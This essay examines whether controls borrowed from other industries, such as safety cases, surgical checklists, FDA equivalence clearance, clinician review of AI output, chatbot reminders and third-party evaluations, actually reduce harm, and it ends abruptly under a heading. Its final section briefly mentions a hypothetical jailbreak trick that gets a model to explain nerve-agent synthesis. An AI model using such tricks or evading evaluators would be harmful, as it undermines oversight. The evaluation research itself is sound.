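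*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers should use safety cases because safety-critical industries have used them and have techniques that can be translated to frontier AI. It adds the condition that developers must actually adopt the relevant techniques. The record of the older industries is irrelevant if a developer borrows only the name.

They think that much of the AI work fails this condition. An engineer's safety case starts with the design and continues until someone scraps the machine. AI safety cases mostly cover the moment of release, and their argument is that a model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of thousands of earlier engineering decisions and not merely because test planes stayed in the air. In one AI template, the claim that a system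 poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough.

These are good criticisms of the translation, but the reasoning that Feakins and colleagues reconstruct has an earlier gap. It starts from the fact that industries have used safety cases, whereas the first test is whether safety cases made those industries safer. Leveson (2011), an aerospace engineer who studies accidents, examined this question in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Most of the papers she found gave opinions or explained how to write a safety case, and did not provide data on whether the method worked.

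One reason is that good comparisons are hard to find. Britain required safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it changed the regulator and many working practices at about the same time. Even if accidents fell afterwards, it would be hard to say how much the safety cases contributed.

Safety cases have failed in at least one well-documented instance. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review (2009), found that it had missed the key dangers. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Engineers call this "paper safety", and Feakins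 and colleagues fear that AI developers could repeat it.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case failed, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often safety cases fail. The people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe and looked for evidence to support that belief. This matters for AI because a company with a finished model and a launch date has at least as strong a motive to do the same. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

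The best argument for safety cases is that when a company writes down each step of its reasoning, an outsider can find the weak one. This argument doesn't depend on the analogy, and researchers could test it without waiting for a disaster. They could plant serious errors in some safety cases and compare how many reviewers find them with how many do when given the same evidence in an ordinary report.

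### A borrowed control that researchers measured

In October 1935 the prototype of a new Boeing bomber crashed in Ohio because the crew had taken off with its controls locked. Army pilots responded by writing a list of things to check before each flight, and checklists became standard in aviation. Seventy years later, the World Health Organization (WHO) adapted the idea for surgery. The surgical team goes through the WHO checklist's 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges.

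The analogy looked fairly good by the three tests. Nobody had run a controlled trial of checklists in aviation, but some crashes had followed directly from skipped items. The mechanism was clearly shared, since surgeons forget routine steps just as pilots do. The analogy also did well on the third test, because infections don't adapt to checklists.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterward, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Governments and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

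Ontario adopted the surgical safety checklist, and from July 2010 its hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after in 101 hospitals, using records of more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

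| | WHO study (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

The Ontario data were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have had a worthwhile benefit. But they rule out a repeat of the WHO result, which would have brought Ontario's death rate down to about 0.38%.

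Part of the difference may come from the design of the first study. It had no comparison hospitals, so the effect of any other improvement during those months would have been credited to the checklist. The hospitals had also chosen to take part, and had local teams who trained staff and collected data. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer settings, which had more room for improvement. Their death rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer hospitals it dropped from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

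In an editorial published with the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a pioneer of research on medical error, wrote that he thought the checklist had probably failed there because people had not really used it. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but ticking a form is quicker than having the conversation it calls for. Pickering, Robertson and colleagues watched 294 operations in England for *Compliance and Use of the World Health Organization Checklist in UK Operating Theatres* (2013). Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of the operations, but the final check in only 9%. When they did the earlier check, they covered all the information only 55% of the time. Critics of the Ontario study also said that three months was too short for teams to change their habits.

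Later studies suggest that the checklist can work when hospitals introduce it with care. In a Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), surgical departments in two hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from the general trend. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme of training and support. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while the rate elsewhere in the state rose slightly. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run than the rest, so the Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence.

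The analogy with aviation was right about how checklists work but a poor guide to what a mandate would achieve. Pilots who skip a checklist risk their own lives, and airlines train crews to work through it together and test them on it. Ontario's requirement that hospitals report using a surgical checklist did not provide the training or habits that had made checklists useful in cockpits. Requiring clinicians to review AI diagnoses could have the same problem if regulators check only for a signature.

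### Analogy written into law

In the United States, about 97% of the AI medical devices that the FDA has authorised reached the market by analogy with an existing device. Under a 1976 law, the maker of a moderate-risk device can get it cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

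The procedure examines resemblance closely, which covers some of the second and third tests, but it is weak on the first. Devices already on the market when the law took effect could stay there, and manufacturers had never had to prove that many of them worked. A new device could be cleared as equivalent to one of those, and the next device as equivalent to the new one. The Institute of Medicine reviewed the system at the FDA's request and concluded in 2011 that clearance was not a determination that a device was safe and effective. It recommended replacing the system.

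Small differences also add up along the chain. If there is a 90% chance at each step that the old evidence still applies, the chance after five steps is 59%. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced an artificial hip back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each step looked modest, but no earlier device had combined the same features, and nobody had to test the combination in patients before it went on sale. The manufacturer recalled the hip in 2010 after it failed in large numbers of people.

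A chain of predicates can also pass on faults. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely as matched devices to have such a recall themselves. Matching may not fully account for some types of device being riskier than others, but the ratio is large.

AI makes it harder to judge how closely a new medical device resembles its predicate, the earlier device used to justify its clearance. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of recently cleared AI devices and found that more than a third descended from products that did not use AI. A neural network that measures tumours may have the same intended use as a conventional program, but it can fail on scans from an unfamiliar machine in ways that the conventional program never did.

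*Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 56% reported a study of clinical performance, and 12 of those 505 studies were randomised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA's clearance process may miss early failures because it does not require tests on patients.

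That is plausible, but their figures can't establish it. About 94% of the devices had no recall, and a recall may be for a minor software fault. Companies with many customers may also find more faults because more people use their products. A stronger study would compare similar devices with and without clinical testing, and count injuries or missed diagnoses.

In February 2026, Reuters reported on a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker had added machine learning in 2021. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years the system was on the market before the change, and at least 100 afterwards, including reports of at least ten injured patients. The reports are unconfirmed, the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury, and the number of operations may have grown. But the reports are a reason to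 ask whether the new version is as safe as the old one, which a finding of equivalence is supposed to establish.

### What analogies are good for

Analogy is still useful, because regulators often have to act before anyone can run a trial. The alternative to copying a rule from another industry is often making one up, and a copied rule at least comes with decades of experience of how people evade it, what it costs and where it fails. The FDA's system also has a practical defence, because requiring a full trial for every small software change would delay improvements that help patients.

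An analogy can also be useful when the two fields are not much alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that many of these writers don't rely on similarity. They use nuclear history to find concepts, to make ambitious proposals thinkable, and to learn what is unlikely to work.

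The last of these can produce quite strong evidence, because a control that failed in favourable conditions will probably fail in worse ones. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2022 study of the project that built the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies got its secrets out of Los Alamos despite wartime security, and Ord concludes that an AI project with equally tight security would still leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind. This is a problem for any company that hopes to keep a long lead through secrecy, even if it operates very differently from Los Alamos. The analogy is weaker for theft of the model itself, since a spy can memorise an idea but would have to copy an enormous file to steal a model.

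Analogies that predict success are better treated as hypotheses. The surgical checklist began as such a hypothesis, and researchers learned most about it from the Norwegian trial, in which departments started using it in random order. A hospital group that wanted a checklist for AI diagnoses could introduce it the same way and count the errors that reach patients.

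## How can a control be tested when the harm is common?

Wrong AI diagnoses reach patients often enough for a hospital group to count them, so the hard part of testing a control is making the comparison fair. As with the surgical checklist, the hospitals that choose a control may be more careful than the rest, and errors may fall after it begins for another reason, such as a better AI model.

### Ways to make the comparison fair

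A randomised trial applies the control to cases chosen at random. For example, a computer might randomly send half of a hospital's AI diagnoses to a clinician for review and let the other half go straight into the record. Apart from the review, the two halves differ only by chance. Both cover the same months and use the same software, so more careful staff or a better model cannot explain a difference in their outcomes. A hospital that refuses to release unreviewed diagnoses can compare two kinds of review instead.

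Randomising case by case fails when using the control changes how a person handles later cases. A clinician who has just read the AI's advice about one feverish child will remember it when the next one arrives. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising clinicians or whole clinics, so that nobody alternates between working with and without the control, but the trial then has to be larger.

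When every clinic insists on having the control, managers can still draw lots for the starting dates, as the Norwegian researchers did with the surgical checklist. Each month, researchers compare the clinics that have started with those still waiting. This works badly for slow effects, because the waiting clinics soon get the control too.

When a law takes effect across a whole state on one day, researchers can't randomly assign who is subject to it. They can instead collect monthly figures for a year or two before and after that date, and do the same in a similar state without the law. If serious errors fall from 4% to 3% of diagnoses in the first state and from 4% to 3.4% in the second, the law's estimated effect is 0.4 percentage points, not 1. The comparison accounts for anything that affected both states, such as a software update, and the figures from before the law show whether the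 states' error rates were already diverging. The estimate could still be wrong if, for example, a new funding scheme began in only one of the states in the same month.

Online services can test a safeguard more easily, by switching it on for a random 10% of users and comparing them with the rest, as software firms do when they test a new button. This makes very large samples easy to get. But someone who is refused may try again from a friend's account, which makes the difference between the groups harder to measure. People may also work harder to get round a filter once everybody faces it, so the effect on 10% of users may not hold for all of them.

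### How many cases a trial needs

A fair comparison can still be too small to show anything. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect (5% significance). If a share p₁ of cases ends in harm without the control and p₂ with it, the approximate number needed is:

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

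The 7.85 comes from the two percentages.

| Harm without the control | Harm with it | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.7 million |

If the harm is ten times rarer, the trial has to be about ten times larger. A weak control needs an even larger trial, since showing that it cuts a 1% harm by a tenth takes more than 30 times as many cases as showing that it halves it. A large hospital group might collect 4,700 AI diagnoses for each arm of the trial fairly quickly, but it will never collect 4.7 million. When a harm is rare enough to require that many, researchers have to test the steps that lead to it instead.

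Randomising clinicians or clinics instead of individual patients further increases the number of patients a trial needs. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra one adds less information. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients in each cluster and r measures how alike their outcomes are. Even with an r of only 0.0056, a trial needs 1.5 times as many patients if each clinician has 90, and more than four times as many if each clinic has 600.

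### Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Human review of AI output is an obvious candidate for such trials, because AI errors are common and nearly everyone wants the control. Texas law and the World Medical Association already call for it. The people whom Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* also wanted a human involved in any medical decision made with AI.

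The natural test of such a rule is to compare AI output that a clinician has checked with unchecked output. Researchers have mostly studied other questions, such as whether doctors do better with AI than without it, or how badly a wrong suggestion misleads them. The second question is at least relevant to how many errors a reviewer would catch.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using and criticising AI, each diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered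 scores only on the three cases where they were planted, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Every doctor in that trial could see AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect support made the professionals much less accurate than they were without AI.

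The most alarming figures come from an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. In ordinary practice, users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures show how much wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often that happens.

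Reviewers did much better in a trial with pathologists reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In this crossover trial, the same pathologists worked both with and without the AI, in random order, so differences in skill between them mattered less. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings, one for every ten AI errors, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists may have made their own mistakes in some of the other 108, so they didn't necessarily catch 90% of the AI's errors, but they clearly weren't accepting its answers automatically.

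There are several possible reasons for the difference. The pathologists could inspect the tissue themselves, just as the radiologists could inspect the mammograms. But the pathologists' AI made its own mistakes, whereas the researchers in Pakistan inserted errors deliberately, and natural errors may be easier to spot. The pathologists' AI was also wrong only 2% of the time, so they had fewer chances to be misled.

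### When a reviewer makes things worse

Several of these papers also report how the AI performed alone. This is the most important comparison for a review rule, and reviewers do poorly in it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the paper's figures imply that the AI was right on 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, or 87.5%, so the physicians would probably have scored higher by accepting every AI answer.

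Other trials found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than without it, but doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

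A competent reviewer can do damage because there are usually many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong. A reviewer who fixes 40% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct diagnoses will fix 40 and spoil 45. Review lowers the number of errors only if:

AI error rate × share of errors fixed > (1 − AI error rate) × share of correct answers spoiled

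If the AI improves until it gets only 20 in 1,000 answers wrong, the same reviewer fixes 8 and spoils 49. To fix as many answers as they spoil, the reviewer could overturn no more than about 0.8% of the correct ones. Most of the trials used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best, so reviewers who intervene freely would probably do even worse on balance with today's best models.

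These trials don't settle the question for real wards. In most of them the doctors worked from written cases, with the relevant facts already picked out, whereas a doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient is grey and sweating even if nobody has typed it in. Some of the questions also came from public collections that the AI may have seen in training. Errors differ in severity too, so a reviewer who catches one missed heart attack but misdiagnoses two rashes has done some good. Still, the evidence is against assuming that a human check must make an AI diagnosis safer.

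### Overseers and discrimination

The largest experiment on human oversight outside medicine concerns hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

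The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but the nationality bias remained because people overrode the AI to suit their own preferences.

The overseers did not defer blindly to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they were no more likely to reject unfair advice than fair advice. Gaudeul and colleagues reasonably conclude that oversight did not prevent discrimination. The study can't establish whether oversight reduced it, because no group of applicants had the generic AI's choices applied automatically. The overseers may well have diluted the generic AI's bias, since they ignored so much of its advice.

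EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clearer rules on when to override an AI, feedback for overseers, and continuous monitoring of the results. Monitoring seems the most promising, because a bias that is undetectable in 12 decisions can be obvious in 12,000. But the experiment didn't test any of these remedies, so they are roughly as unproven as human oversight was before the experiment.

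### Do explanations or training help?

A common response is that reviewers need to see the AI's reasons. *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* (Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 20 staff of a European stroke project, where explainability was among the key issues raised. The trials suggest that whether this helps depends a great deal on the kind of explanation.

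*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups and asked to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. The bare diagnosis added 5 points and the list 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

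When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of diagnoses still went along with it in 63% to 80% of cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30%, about the same as with a bare diagnosis. These rates depend on few cases, since GPT-4 got four of the 20 cases wrong when it reasoned step by step and seven when it made a list. Its higher accuracy when reasoning accounts for some of the benefit, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

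The radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, even though one helped much more than the others. So if a panel of these radiologists had been asked to vote on which format a guideline should require, they might have had no idea which to choose.

Sources can mislead in a similar way. In the dermatology study, the physician was initially right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions. When the physician thought that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35%). Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how convincing the sources looked, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But the gap is large, and *AI Consilium* mentions a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations failed to undo the effect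 of biased AI advice. An explanation seems to help when it gives the reviewer a step to check, and to hurt when it only makes the answer look well supported.

The evidence on training is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken the course, and wrong advice still misled them, but without an untrained group we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. Experience gives some protection, as it did with the mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, in which the odds that the AI swayed a more senior trainee were about a tenth of those for a junior one. The sample is too small to estimate that figure precisely.

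To find out which order of review works better for its own staff, a hospital could randomly assign some clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and others to see the AI's first. It could measure how many errors each group catches by mixing in old cases with known answers and planted mistakes, which put no patient at risk.

### When the AI checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool to check clinicians' work. The tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The clinician decides what to do. In the first version, clinicians had to ask for advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background on every visit, so it could also catch mistakes the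 clinician didn't suspect.

That first study covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all of those who answered a survey said it improved care. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child, who turned out to have a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day. Her story shows that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or misleads clinicians.

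*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 of Penda's clinics. The team randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients. They expected 2% of patients to have a treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or an emergency referral, and wanted to be able to detect a fall to 1%. By the formula, that takes about 2,300 patients per group. Multiplying by 1.5 to account for clustering gives about 3,500 per group, and the team aimed for 9,000 in total to allow for patients they would lose track of. Neither the patients nor the staff who telephoned them afterwards knew which group each patient was in.

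Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, there were about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The groups were badly unbalanced within clinics, which could explain the reversal. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24, so a difference between clinics could easily hide a small effect. Randomizing separately within each clinic would have made this imbalance less likely.

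The trial therefore rules out a halving of treatment failures fairly convincingly, but a modest benefit is still quite possible. Other results were clearly good. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that notes were better, and diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate, with the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Part of the explanation may be that clinicians often didn't act on the advice. The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of those visits and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%. The larger problem here was that clinicians made too little use of good advice, whereas doctors in the trials with written cases trusted wrong advice too much.

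Deaths and hospital stays would be the most convincing outcomes, but only 31 patients had either, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

### When the stand-in improves and the harm does not

Better diagnoses and treatment plans may not lead to healthier patients. In a similar case, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found that drugs for irregular heartbeats raised deaths. Many doctors had believed that suppressing extra beats saved lives, because people who had them frequently after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly.

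The CAST investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra heartbeats a drug suppressed to either that drug or a placebo. The surrogate outcome had therefore improved before the comparison began. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989.

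The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms in a damaged heart. No doctor could have worked this out from individual patients, because when someone dies a few months after a heart attack, the heart attack is the obvious explanation. Only comparison with the placebo group revealed the extra deaths.

A control on AI can go wrong in the same way, by improving what people measure while causing harm in another way. For clinician review, the number of wrong diagnoses left after review is a better surrogate than the number of AI errors corrected, because it includes errors the reviewer introduced. This count still leaves out harm from delays, so at least one large trial should measure harm to patients directly.

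### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some people become closely attached to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and legislators worry about users who become dependent or suicidal. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025 according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that the notice must appear at the start of each session and at least every three hours, and must state that the AI is a computer program that cannot feel human emotions.

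Other states have followed, with variations. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists five states, including New York, that require a reminder every three hours for all users, and four, including California, that require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California's law took effect in January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's will take effect in January 2027.

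The case for reminders is an argument from mechanism. It holds that people get attached because the chatbot seems human, so reminding them that it isn't should weaken the attachment. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* offers some evidence that the label matters, describing an experiment in which people opened up more to a chatbot when they thought it was a person. But those people had been misled, whereas someone who downloads a companion app already knows it is a chatbot.

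Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made this objection in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that reminders are unlikely to help users much if they knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could add to the distress of people already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may not benefit from hearing, at a low moment, that it can't care about them. This is also an argument from mechanism, and they don't claim to have tested it. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

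Another weakness is that a reminder shown after three hours will never reach a teenager who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night. An editorial, *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, argues more broadly that the chatbot's responses, not the notices it displays, protect a distressed adolescent late at night.

Researchers could settle much of this with a kind of trial they already know how to run. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week experiment in which people used the companion app Replika or played a game. The researchers wanted to test whether seeing the chatbot as human-like drives its social effects, the step that reminders are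 supposed to interrupt. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggested that chatbot conversations can leave people lonelier.

To test reminders, a companion app's developer could randomly assign new adult users to three groups in places where the law doesn't require reminders. One group would see a single notice at sign-up, another would see New York's reminders, and a third would see a gentler message that points to human company or help. Researchers would measure loneliness and emotional dependence after four weeks and again after several months. They would need about 6,300 people per group, not far from the size of the French experiment, to detect a small difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation on a loneliness scale. If a crisis such as self-harm affected 1 user in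 1,000 and reminders halved that rate, detecting the change would take about 47,000 people per group, which only a company with a popular app could provide.

The researchers should decide beforehand to analyse the most isolated users separately and to stop the trial if those users get worse. If a tenth of users are isolated, reminders could harm all of them and still look good on average. The state laws offer a second source of evidence. California requires the three-hour reminder for minors but not for adults, so researchers could compare how the two groups changed after January 2026 with how the same groups changed in a state without a law.

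If dependence fell and isolated users did no worse, a measured effect would support the laws. If nothing changed, the remaining argument for the laws would be that people have a right to know what they are talking to, and one clear notice at the start might satisfy that right.

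## Do outside evaluations and disclosure rules change what companies do?

Like any other testing, an outside evaluation reduces harm only if someone acts on what it finds. Experts rate outside audits among the best controls available, and anyone who turns that opinion into a requirement is relying on five steps:

1. Access: the evaluator sees enough of the model, and of the company, to find a problem.
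2. Finding: the evaluator finds a real problem and reports it.
3. Response: the company changes something as a result.
4. Verified fix: someone checks that the change worked.
5. Less harm: the problem would otherwise have hurt people.

If evaluators find 60% of a model's serious problems, the company tries to fix half of those, and 70% of its fixes work, then evaluation removes 21% of the serious problems. Disclosure rules work through similar steps, but a customer, journalist or official has to notice the problem in what the company publishes and press for a fix.

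Outside evaluations can fail before they have a chance to influence companies. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

A contract can also keep a finding from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an exit clause may encourage a company to take part in a review, but lets it block adverse findings, so that outsiders learn only that the review happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to better terms for METR's Frontier Risk Report. They gave the evaluator non-public information and let it publish without their approval, although the public version leaves out some context without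 marking each omission. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. If they keep that commitment, the weakest part of the process may be what the companies do with the results.

### What happened to 179 findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure the link between outside evaluations and what companies do in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

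Most of the findings did not call for a repair. Casper and colleagues classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own public safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response. It had to be a concrete mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%.

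This standard is strict. In a hypothetical case, an institute reports that a certain trick gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the company announces that it retrained its filter because of the report, that counts as a response. Retraining the filter but announcing only "improved safety" doesn't count, nor does saying that it takes the report seriously.

Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on policy. They found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. Effects on policy matter because some evaluators work mainly for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety.

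### How much the 86% shows

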